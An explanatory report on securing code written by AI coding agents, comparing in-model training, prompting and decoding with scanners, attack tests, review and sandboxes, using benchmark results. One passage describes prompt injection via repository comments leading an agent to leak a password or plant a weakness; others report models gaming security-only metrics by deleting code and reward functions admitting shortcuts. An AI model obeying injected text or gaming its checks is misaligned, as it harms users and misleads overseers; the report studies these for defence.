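# Should code security be enforced inside the model or by external scanners?

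## What does it mean to enforce security inside the model or outside it?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a code repository and runs commands with limited human input. Its user typically says what the software should do and leaves the rest to the agent, which many people call vibe coding. The resulting code often works but has flaws that attackers can exploit. In-model enforcement addresses this by making the model itself produce secure code, through training, instructions, or control over how it picks each piece of text. An external check is anything outside that model that inspects, tests, confines or blocks its code.

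### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and a mount service

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Each vulnerability results from a weakness, a condition in the code that can make a system vulnerable under certain circumstances. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains the standard catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and gives each type of weakness a number. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a specific flaw in a specific product receives a CVE identifier instead, once the flaw is public.

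The example below contains weakness number 78, operating-system command injection. According to MITRE's *CWE-78*, it arises when a program builds a system command partly from outside input without neutralising the characters that could change what the command does.

The example comes from *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a set of 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For one task, the researchers removed a single file from a Java web application and asked six AI models, each working as an agent, to write a replacement. The file was a mount service, which attaches a disk or network share to a computer's file system. It does this by running the system's mount command with four stored values: the file system type, the options, the source path and the target path. The 322-line specification described all of this but never mentioned security or specified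 how the program should start the command.

Four models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) passed the values to the operating system as a list of separate arguments. The system treats a stored path as one argument, whatever it contains. Claude Fable 5 explained, without being asked, that it did this "so stored fields cannot inject commands". Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the same values into one string and passed it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A shell acts on characters that separate commands, so anyone who can store a path in these versions of the service can make the server run a command of their own.

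All six versions passed the 12 functional tests, but only the four that used a list passed the 3 security tests. The functional tests did not reveal the difference because they checked what the service should do, and both designs do that on ordinary paths. The flaw is an extra behaviour that no requirement ruled out. MITRE's glossary describes a product's security policy, the set of behaviours that count as valid, as generally implicit, so someone who writes tests from the written requirements has nothing to test the extra behaviour against.

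More testing of the same sort doesn't help. In another of the benchmark's tasks, Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks for a service that imports configuration files, and found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 33 checks, none of which used malicious input, but failed all four hidden security tests.

### Scoring the result

On the mount service, the six models together score 100% on the functional tests and 67% on the security tests. Their joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes both, is also 67%.

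Security alone is a poor measure because an empty file is never vulnerable. Suppose a seventh model had submitted an empty file, and a scanner had judged all seven submissions, getting the first six right. The security score would rise from 67% to 71%. The joint pass rate would fall to 57%, which better reflects that the seventh model did no work.

In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) re-examined four techniques for making models write safer code. In one case, a model first wrote a function that worked but handled file paths unsafely. With a security technique switched on, the same model returned only the import lines and the function's opening declaration, with no body. That output would count as a success in any evaluation that measured security alone. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) also warns about such "garbage code". When Wu and colleagues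 built their benchmark, they guarded against this problem by running an agent that changed nothing and removing the scenarios in which it passed the security tests.

The joint pass rate also has a drawback, because it gives code missing one trivial line the same score as no code. Dai and colleagues therefore propose SAFE, a measure that gives partial credit. For a single piece of code, it equals $s \cdot (e^{p}-1)/(e-1)$, where $s$ is 1 if the evaluators find no vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the share of functional tests that the code passes. Secure code that passes half its tests scores about 0.38, while insecure code scores 0 no matter how many tests it passes.

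### Where a defence could act

Someone could prevent or limit the injection at at least eight points between the training of a model and the day an attacker reaches the mount service. The first three in the table are in-model enforcement, and the other five are external checks.

| Point | When it acts | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before the task exists | Examples of other code, or rewards for it |
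| Instructions | At the start of the task | The wording that the user or operator supplies |
| Decoding | As the model picks each token | The text so far, and a preference for some continuations |
| Static analysis | Once there is code | The source text and a set of fixed rules |
| AI review | Once there is code | The source text and any context the reviewer receives |
| Attack tests | Once the program runs | The program's response to hostile input |
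| Human approval | Before merge or release | The change, and what the reviewer knows about the system |
| Sandbox | While the program is in service | Its requests for files, commands and network access |

Training would make the model use the list of arguments by default. Two of the techniques that Dai and colleagues examined, SVEN and SafeCoder, adjust a model's weights using snippets of code with and without vulnerabilities. No further step is needed after training, and the developer doesn't need to know that command injection exists. But training can only make the model less likely to write the shell version and can't rule it out. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), found that models can identify a relevant security principle and still fail to apply it in the code.

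An instruction takes one sentence to write. When Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with a general request for secure code added to every task, the joint pass rate of three of them rose by 15 to 21 points, though most tasks still failed. A more specific instruction, such as "never start a shell", would probably work better for the mount service, but someone has to think of it and the model has to follow it.

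Control of decoding acts later still. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a decoding algorithm chooses each token from the likely candidates. CodeGuard+, another technique in the study by Dai and colleagues, changes that algorithm to favour tokens that lead to secure code. In the mount service, it could steer the model away from the shell as the model begins to write the call. This method requires some idea in advance of which mistake to avoid. It also requires access to the decoding step, which commercial providers did not offer when Dai and colleagues ran their tests.

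Static analysis checks finished source code for weaknesses using fixed rules, without running the code. CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, has a rule that closely fits the example. GitHub's *Building a command line with string concatenation* marks a command joined into one string as bad and an array of arguments as good. A related rule, described in GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, checks for user input that reaches a command call. If a rule fires, the project can refuse to merge the change. The scan then acts as a security gate, a step that code must pass before merge or release.

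With the mount service, such a scan can miss vulnerable code (a false negative) or flag safe code (a false positive). The service reads its paths from storage, but by default CodeQL treats only network requests as untrusted. In *Editing your configuration of default setup*, GitHub tells teams to add databases as a source if their data might be hostile. If a team hasn't done this, the rule that follows user input may miss the vulnerability. False positives led GitHub to lower the precision rating of the concatenation rule from high to medium, according to its release notes for *CodeQL 2.22.1* (2025). The rule was flagging strings that the programmer had fixed in advance and an attacker could not change.

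Scanners also differ on what counts as safe. The Java rule in AWS's *OS command injection* marks even the list version as noncompliant when an argument comes straight from a web request. One reason for the stricter view is argument injection (CWE-88), a related weakness listed by MITRE, in which the receiving program treats a value as an option and changes its behaviour. A list keeps a stored path away from the shell, but it does not make every value safe for the mount command.

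An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find flaws in code. It can in principle notice things a rule cannot express, such as that certain paths come from users even though the code reads them from a database. It tends to raise false alarms, whereas a scanner tends to miss flaws, at least in the older models that Dai and colleagues tested. Their hand-checked results included 21 vulnerable code samples and 21 safe ones. The scanner CodeQL caught 2 of the vulnerable samples and raised no false alarms. Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged all 42 samples, so its verdicts did not help distinguish vulnerable code from safe code.

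Attack tests run the program and try to break it. The benchmark's three security tests store a hostile source or target path, trigger a mount, and check for evidence that an extra command ran. This is the most direct evidence on the list, since it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the code, and it correctly separated the four safe versions from the two unsafe ones. But attack tests cover only the attacks their writers thought of. These three test the two paths, so they would miss a flaw that an attacker could reach only through the stored options.

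A person who approves the change can refuse it for any reason, including one that doesn't appear in the code. MITRE rates manual review of source code as highly effective against command injection if reviewers have time to examine every potentially vulnerable operation. That condition is hard to meet for agent-written software. Wu and colleagues observe that people who code with agents check whether the program works and rarely inspect the code.

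The last point is a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and credentials a running program can reach. The flaw remains and the injection still succeeds, but the sandbox restricts what the attacker's command can do. A policy that let the service start only approved programs could stop many injected commands outright. MITRE still rates sandboxing as having limited effectiveness here, because it may only reduce the scope of an attack. The mount service is also hard to confine, because mounting a file system normally requires administrator rights and an injected command runs with the service's rights.

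### Secure code and a safe agent

All of this concerns the code that the agent leaves behind. Discussions of "AI coding security" often confuse this with a separate question, whether the agent does harm while it works. An agent runs commands, installs packages and may hold passwords or access keys, so it could write a flawless mount service and delete someone's files in the process.

The benchmark shows the opposite case. Wu and colleagues ran every agent in a container (a sealed-off environment) with no network access. The container limited the damage the agents could do while they worked, but it did not affect the quality of the Java they wrote, and two of the six still delivered a service attackers could take over. The word "sandbox" therefore covers two separate protections, one around the agent during development and one around the finished program in use. An organisation can easily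 have one without the other.

Researchers measure the security of generated code separately from the agent's conduct. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collects incidents from GitHub in which coding assistants caused trouble with no attacker involved, and distinguishes these operational failures from vulnerabilities in generated code. The RedCode benchmark, described in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026), has one part for generating risky code and another for executing it. The same paper adds that a model's refusal in words may not match what it does.

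Prompt injection connects the two problems. An attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads, such as a comment in a repository, and the model follows them. The attacker might have the model leak a password immediately or leave a weakness in the code to exploit later. A sandbox around the agent can help with the leak, but only something that examines the code or confines the finished program can help with the weakness.

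### The main positions

Some researchers would put most of the effort into the model. *SecureVibe* (2026) compares a stronger and a weaker agent and finds that the stronger one more often plans, writes and tests security measures that nobody requested. It proposes training agents to do this. Wu and colleagues also favour such training, and they argue for adding a second model as a reviewer because the models in their benchmark produced secure solutions to different sets of tasks.

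Others doubt that one model can guard another. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) argues that an attacker who can trick one agent might also trick two, and cites research that calls for keeping a human in the review. A third group prefers scanners, attack tests and sandboxes, whose rules stay the same whichever model wrote the code. Older security practice mostly uses protections both inside and outside the code. For command injection, MITRE recommends separate arguments in the code and running the program with the lowest possible privileges.

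## How often do coding agents write insecure code?

When a task touches a part of a program that once had a real vulnerability, 2026 coding agents usually write code that works and usually leave the vulnerability in. The most detailed evidence comes from the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the source of the mount service example. Of the six agents Wu and colleagues tested, the best wrote working, secure code on 25.1% of tasks and the worst on 16.4%. Other tests of 2026 models report rates as high as 87%, so the result depends on what the model has to do in each test.

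### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, covering seven languages and 24 CWE types. Of the vulnerabilities, 115 were public, and five security experts took the other 35 from Java applications at their own companies. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks of different sizes. In a function task, the agent fills in only the functions that contained the flaw (a median of 94 missing lines). In a file task, it rewrites the affected files (480 lines), and in a repository task, it rebuilds a whole section of the project (2,480 lines).

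The specifications had to describe what the code should do without hinting at the flaw. The model Qwen3.8-Max drafted them without seeing the fix, because a writer who has seen it tends to reveal it. A second agent, which had the fix, rewrote any clause that revealed it or required the vulnerable design. The five experts then checked every clause again.

The hidden security tests also needed fixing, because many of those that came with the public vulnerabilities only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could pass them by adding a comment. The experts replaced these with tests that attack the running program. As a control, the researchers pasted the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and dropped any task if that version passed its security tests. Each agent had one attempt per task and could not ask anyone questions.

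The benchmark is deliberately hard. Every task involves code where human developers had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured public vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects. The results therefore don't show how much of all agent-written code is vulnerable, since much of the code in an ordinary project never handles hostile input or sensitive data. But the security tests check for only one known vulnerability per task, so code that passes them could still have other flaws.

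### Results

| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Working and secure at all three sizes | Working and secure, with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
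| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | not run |

Functional ability is a poor predictor of security here. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest joint pass rate. Even for Claude Fable 5, only 28% of working code was secure, so a developer who accepted its code because it worked would usually have accepted a vulnerability.

Agents that took more steps didn't write more secure code either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and wrote secure code on fewer tasks.

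Functional scores fell as tasks grew, but joint pass rates did not fall by much, except for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also had the steepest functional decline. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original design, including its flaw, because that design shaped the surrounding code, whereas an agent that rebuilds the whole module chooses its own data flow and checks.

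The experts examined 120 failed attempts, 20 per model, and found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including its vulnerability. Among the other models, GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the specification was ambiguous, and sometimes wrote security checks that the program never called.

### Which flaws the agents avoid

The average hides large differences between kinds of weakness. Wu and colleagues grouped the 24 CWE types into eight families by what a defence has to do.

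| Family | Typical defence | Vulnerabilities | Joint pass rate, six models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Check lengths and empty values | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Keep file access inside a permitted directory | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | Keep data separate from commands | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Refuse to build arbitrary objects from uploaded data | 7 | 19.0% |
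| Access control | Check who may act | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject bad or excessive input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse certain destinations | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold certain data | 8 | 0.7% |

The last figure amounts to one success in 144 attempts.

A memory-safety task from libheif, an image library, shows why the top family is easier. The agent had to write code that follows references from one image to another, and the original code crashed when an image had no references. Five of the six models avoided the crash. Qwen3.8-Max did so with a loop that stops when the list is empty, which is the normal way to write one, and the record of its work contains no mention of an attack. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote code with the same structure as the original, and it crashed in the same way.

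In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker couldn't reach directly. LocalAI, an application for running AI models, loads model catalogues from addresses that users supply, and an address can point to a file on the server's own disk. The real fix allows only files inside the models directory. All six agents wrote code that would read any file and return its contents. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its version carefully, but all its test files were inside the permitted directory.

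The information-exposure example comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One of its settings is the password for a signing key, and syft includes its settings in reports that users publish. All six agents labelled the password field like the fields around it, so the password appeared in the reports. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the reports included the section containing the password, and treated this as correct.

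Wu and colleagues conclude that models handle the parts of security that are ordinary good coding, such as checking lengths, but miss policies that nobody stated, such as which files a server may read for a stranger. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Access control depends heavily on unstated policy, yet it scored about the same as deserialization, where the defence can be as simple as choosing the library's safe parser. Joint pass rates also differ within the injection family, with 34.7% for operating-system command injection and 4.9% for code injection, in which the program runs an attacker's input as code.

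If the explanation is right for the lowest families, external checks are limited too, because a scanner or reviewer that has only the source code doesn't have the missing policy either.

### What a reminder changes

The prompts in the main runs did not mention security. For the reruns, shown in the last column of the results table, Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence request for secure code that ended by asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

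GPT-5.6-Sol's joint pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, a net gain of 97 tasks, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. The sentence contained no information about any particular flaw, so the model already had the knowledge it needed for those tasks and had not used it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points, so the amount of knowledge left unused varies a lot between models.

Even with the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working but vulnerable code on 41% of all tasks. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack secure-coding knowledge. The results by vulnerability type partly support this interpretation. The three models that improved reached about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but stayed near the bottom on server-side request forgery and information exposure.

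But testing with a general reminder can't show whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to connect it to the task. These models probably know that passwords should stay out of published reports, but in the syft runs, which had no reminder, no agent mentioned that the field was a password.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked three agents whether the vulnerable code each had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Without being asked, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in only 11.8% of its closing messages, and GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

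So agents probably have much of the security knowledge they seem to lack, but don't use it. This result may not apply to unstated policies, though, because all of these flaws were memory-safety errors, the kind that agents handle best.

### The effect of insecure surrounding code

Sun and colleagues mainly study where such flaws come from. An agent normally reads the existing code before adding to it, and that code often has vulnerabilities. The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

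In the first experiment, agents built 96 small web services from scratch, in a project folder that was either empty or contained up to five finished, unrelated services. Compared with an empty folder, the share of correct and secure results fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing services were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

The second experiment used 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. In each task, the agent filled in a missing piece of code in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the relevant safety check and one where it didn't. The rate of secure code differed between the two versions by an average of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it wasn't. In one pair of runs on the smart-card software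 OpenSC, it read a neighbouring file, copied the length check when the file had one, and omitted it otherwise.

The gap is probably much larger because agents could ignore the neighbouring web services but needed the surrounding C code to do the task. The second experiment had no neutral version, so some of the 35 points must come from secure examples helping the agent rather than insecure ones harming it. The experiment was also small, and the researchers counted code as functional if the project compiled.

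The agents seem to copy specific patterns from nearby code. Nearby vulnerabilities of a type that couldn't occur in the new service had only small and inconsistent effects, so bad code nearby does not appear to make agents write less secure code in general. When asked to explain their vulnerable code, agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project. Such explanations are weak evidence of a model's actual reasons, but here they agree with an experiment that changed only the nearby code.

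Developers often tell an agent to match the style of the existing code. In the C and C++ projects, this instruction widened the gap for all five agents, to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. A warning not to copy bugs, or a general request for secure code, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't. In the web services, secure similar code also helped less with the warning than with the instruction to match its style. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code, without getting better at telling good examples from bad ones.

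Sun and colleagues worry that each vulnerability an agent copies will become an example for it to copy again. They tested only one round of copying, so it is unknown how quickly a real project would become less secure. Their results suggest that fixing old vulnerabilities makes an agent's new code safer, and they advise developers to fix them before giving an agent new work. They also recommend training models on tasks where the existing code is vulnerable, and suggest that agents review their code after writing it.

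### Why other tests give different figures

People worried about the security of AI-written code before coding agents existed. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues, which found that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's security-relevant completions were vulnerable. That figure is now only of historical interest, because Copilot at the time completed short pieces of code for a programmer.

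Companies today may most often quote the figure from Veracode, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Veracode's prompts did not mention security. Neither did those in the main runs by Wu and colleagues, whose best result was less than half of Veracode's average.

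The scoring explains little of this. Veracode's figure covers only security, but the six agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark scored just 18% to 26% on security alone. The tasks explain more. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) used 80 tasks, limited to four languages and four categories of vulnerability. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), an account of the previous edition, the model can write the code in either a secure or an insecure way. It works as a plain model, with no repository to explore or old design to copy.

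The average depends heavily on which categories Veracode chose, because there are so few. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a 15% pass rate on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.

Veracode benefits if customers believe AI-written code is dangerous, and its press release recommends its own products as the remedy. The same goes for Checkmarx, another security company, which funded a study by Ilya Kabanov. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the four models in that study solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both functional and secure. Checkmarx says it did not design the tests. Commercial interest can't fully explain the low scores, however, because Wu and colleagues found scores just as low, and many of these researchers work for Alibaba,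 which makes one of the models they tested.

CWEval is at the other extreme, with 119 short tasks whose solutions average 10 lines. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Sonnet 5.5 and a prompt that stressed security. About 87% of its answers passed both kinds of test. The kind of flaw is a likelier reason than short length alone, since code for larger tasks was no less secure in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. In one CWEval task, for example, the code stores a value in a web header and needs to refuse line breaks, a local check much like the one in libheif.

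### Newer models

Models newer than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 do better. The clearest comparison comes from Endor Labs, also a security vendor, which tests agents on tasks from the SusVibes benchmark (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agents rewrite code that was once part of a security fix and are told to follow security best practices. In March 2026, Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* reported a joint pass rate of 10.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, against 19.6% for Fable 5. Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026) reported 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, against 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

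These gains come partly from the newer models completing more tasks. But the share of working code that is also secure rose too, from about 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Veracode's claim that security has stalled can still be true, because Veracode averages over many models, including old and small ones, and gives them no security instructions.

The scores exclude solutions that Endor Labs judged the agent had recalled or looked up. If those counted, Claude Opus 5 would score 46.4% instead of 32.4% and would beat Fable 5.1. Any benchmark built from public vulnerabilities has this problem. Wu and colleagues removed the project history and cut off internet access, but they could not remove what models had learned in training. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is therefore a poor way to measure progress. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2% in Wu and colleagues' reminder runs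 and 20.1% at Endor Labs, even though the instructions were similar.

Agents also show an early sign of progress on unstated policies. One Endor Labs task involves Home Assistant, a home-automation program whose error log was open to anyone on the network. Fable 5.1 read the login code, found that the program served certain files without checking who asked for them, and changed the log to require a login. According to Compagna, no other agent on the leaderboard had solved that task.

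## Can a model be trained to write secure code?

Models can be trained to write secure code more often, up to a point. Several research groups have done this with open models, and the best methods from 2026 do it without making much else worse. Earlier methods raised security scores largely by making models write code that no longer worked. The gains in secure, working code are mostly between 2 and 14 percentage points, and nearly all the evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones developers use.

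### Training on vulnerable and fixed pairs

The oldest approach uses pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a vulnerability and one without. SVEN (2023) and SafeCoder (2024) both work this way. SVEN's dataset is small, with 803 pairs according to *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026).

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and fine-tuning is further training that shifts those probabilities. Here it makes the tokens of the fixed program more likely and those of the vulnerable program less likely. But the two programs are usually almost identical. Two versions of the mount service, for example, might differ only in the one or two lines that start the command. If every token counted equally, most of the training would go into text unrelated to security.

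SVEN and SafeCoder therefore count only the parts that differ, as Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, explains in a review of 628 studies. For the fixed program, training of this kind minimises

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gives it after reading the earlier tokens, and $m_t$ is 1 where the two programs differ and 0 elsewhere.

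*DeepGuard* (2026) adds a component that scores each token for security and trains the model so that the secure program gets a higher average score than the vulnerable one. Other terms in the training objective preserve the model's fluency and its ability to write working code.

### Training on preferences

ProSec (2024) treats security as a preference. For each task, the model sees a secure answer and a vulnerable one, and training widens the gap between them. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, reproduced ProSec with its original algorithm, SimPO, which minimises

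$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\bar{\ell}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{vulnerable}}) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer, $\gamma$ is the margin by which the secure answer should lead, $\beta$ sets the weight of the gap, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

The averages cover the whole program, so a one-line difference barely changes them. Kadam reports that SimPO was found ineffective for security during the development of a later method, Localized Preference Optimization, which went back to counting only the security-relevant tokens.

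### Steering the model as it writes

CodeGuard+, the decoding method described earlier, can, for example, steer generated C code towards a text-writing function that respects a length limit. It also adds a hint to the prompt, such as the function's name.

Kadam notes that constrained decoding required constraints to be written by hand for each of the 91 tasks in the CodeGuard+ benchmark, based on the weakness that task might provoke. The method also reduced Llama3-8B's share of working answers from 82.2% to 72.2%. Newer decoding methods replace the handwritten constraints with a small security model or adjust the main model's activations, but they still require access to the inside of the model.

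### Security and function on the same code

According to *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, the studies behind these methods mostly measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. A method could therefore score well on both sets even if none of its secure code worked.

Dai and colleagues measured security and functional correctness on the same code. They tested SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec on up to five open models, and also tried PromSec on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. PromSec scans the code, repairs it with a separate neural network, and has the model write a new prompt from the repaired version. All 2,341 Python tasks had functional tests, and code counted as secure only if none of three scanners flagged it.

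They reported the joint pass rate and SAFE@$k$, which averages their partial-credit measure, SAFE, over a model's top $k$ answers. The results are for $k = 1$, one answer per task.

On BigCodeBench, which supplied about half the tasks, every technique except CodeGuard+ lowered both combined scores compared with using no technique. PromSec cut GPT-3.5's joint pass rate from 32% to 24%, even though the scanners found fewer flaws. CodeGuard+ raised the scores of CodeLlama and Mistral but lowered those of DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It also had an unusual advantage, because Dai and colleagues chose its constraints after scanning what each model wrote without it.

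Much of the damage was to code that was already secure and working. On BigCodeBench, one of the techniques broke an average of 42% of such answers.

The researchers then read the cases in which DeepSeek-Coder's working but vulnerable code had become secure but broken:

| Technique | Cases | Deleted the risky code | Nonsense or irrelevant code | Still vulnerable, but scanners missed it | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
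| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In 143 of the 183 cases, the supposed fix was to remove the code that did the risky part of the job. One SVEN-style failure was the word "task" repeated over and over.

The techniques sometimes added vulnerabilities too. When asked to copy a spreadsheet, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote safe code that read the data and saved it to a new file. With CodeGuard+, its code built a copy command as a single string and passed it to the shell, the same flaw that two models put in the mount service.

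These results are limited because the models are old and small, all the tasks are short Python functions, and another language model wrote the functional tests for half of them. Those tasks were also so hard that GPT-4o solved only 9%. Dai and colleagues argue that the problems come from how the techniques work, not from the models. Later studies also found that SafeCoder made models worse, but they tested models of similar age and size, so they can't rule out the models as the cause.

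### Reinforcement learning with a learned judge

Training on pairs shows a model good answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Wu, Du and colleagues built a reinforcement learning system called SecCoderX.

The researchers first needed tasks in which a model was likely to make security mistakes. They took vulnerable code from public datasets and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe projects where similar code might appear. Gemini then generated programming tasks for those projects that were likely to lead to the same weakness, without mentioning security or requesting anything unsafe. This produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWE types and five languages.

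The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to find vulnerabilities. It works out what the code does, lists possible weaknesses, and checks each one. It is also told which weakness the task was meant to provoke. On four sets of labelled code, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but only 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Its overall accuracy score was slightly better than GPT-4.1's. During training, each vulnerability the judge misses rewards the code-writing model for insecure code.

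A judge alone would invite the shortcuts that Dai and colleagues found, since an empty file has no vulnerabilities. Running functional tests would prevent that, but writing good tests for 24,000 tasks was too expensive. SecCoderX instead compares each new answer with the one the model gave before training. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}} \cdot r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

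The security term $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the judge considers the code secure and 0 otherwise.

The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ penalizes empty files and files with much of their code removed. It is 1 if the new code is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond that. The range allows more lengthening than shortening because most security fixes add code, such as a check.

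The structure term $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the original code's syntax tree (the nesting of its loops, conditions and calls, ignoring names) reappears in the new version. This discourages code that has the right length but does something different. The format term $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the model marks its answer as code, which discourages malformed output.

The last part of the formula multiplies security by length and structure, so a secure answer earns most of its reward only if it also resembles the original. The formula gives these scores to some typical answers, assuming correct formatting:

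| Answer | Judge's verdict | Length term | Structure term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable code, unchanged | Vulnerable | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Empty file | Secure | −2 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Unrelated code of similar length | Secure | 1 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Proper fix with some restructuring | Secure | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Original with a few risky lines deleted | Secure | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |

The reward clearly blocks the empty file but is much weaker against the other shortcuts. Because it doesn't check whether the program works, unrelated code scores three times as much as working code with a flaw, and deleting a few risky lines can score higher than a real fix. The reward doesn't rule out these cases, though they may be rare because a model's answers in practice will mostly start from something reasonable.

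### How well it worked

Wu, Du and colleagues measured success with the effective safety rate. This metric multiplies each answer's security score (1 or 0) by a functional score between 0 and 1, then averages the results over all answers. It is close to SAFE but gives more partial credit, so secure code that passes half its tests scores 0.5, compared with 0.38 under SAFE.

| Model | No security training | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
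|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 20.0% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 28.4% | 13.1% | 19.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 20.2% | 35.8% |

SecCoderX improved the rate by about 10% relative to the untrained models (2 to 3.5 points), while the two earlier methods reduced it by between 14% and 54%. The trade-off between security and function is therefore avoidable, at least on these tasks. SecCoderX also preserved general coding ability. On HumanEval+, a standard set of short programming problems, it raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 80% to 83%, while SafeCoder cut it to 62%.

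The size of the security gain is less certain. The rates above are averages across two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and CWEval. For two of the three models, most of the gain came from CyberSecEval, which has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, CodeLlama got slightly worse and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained only 1.4 points.

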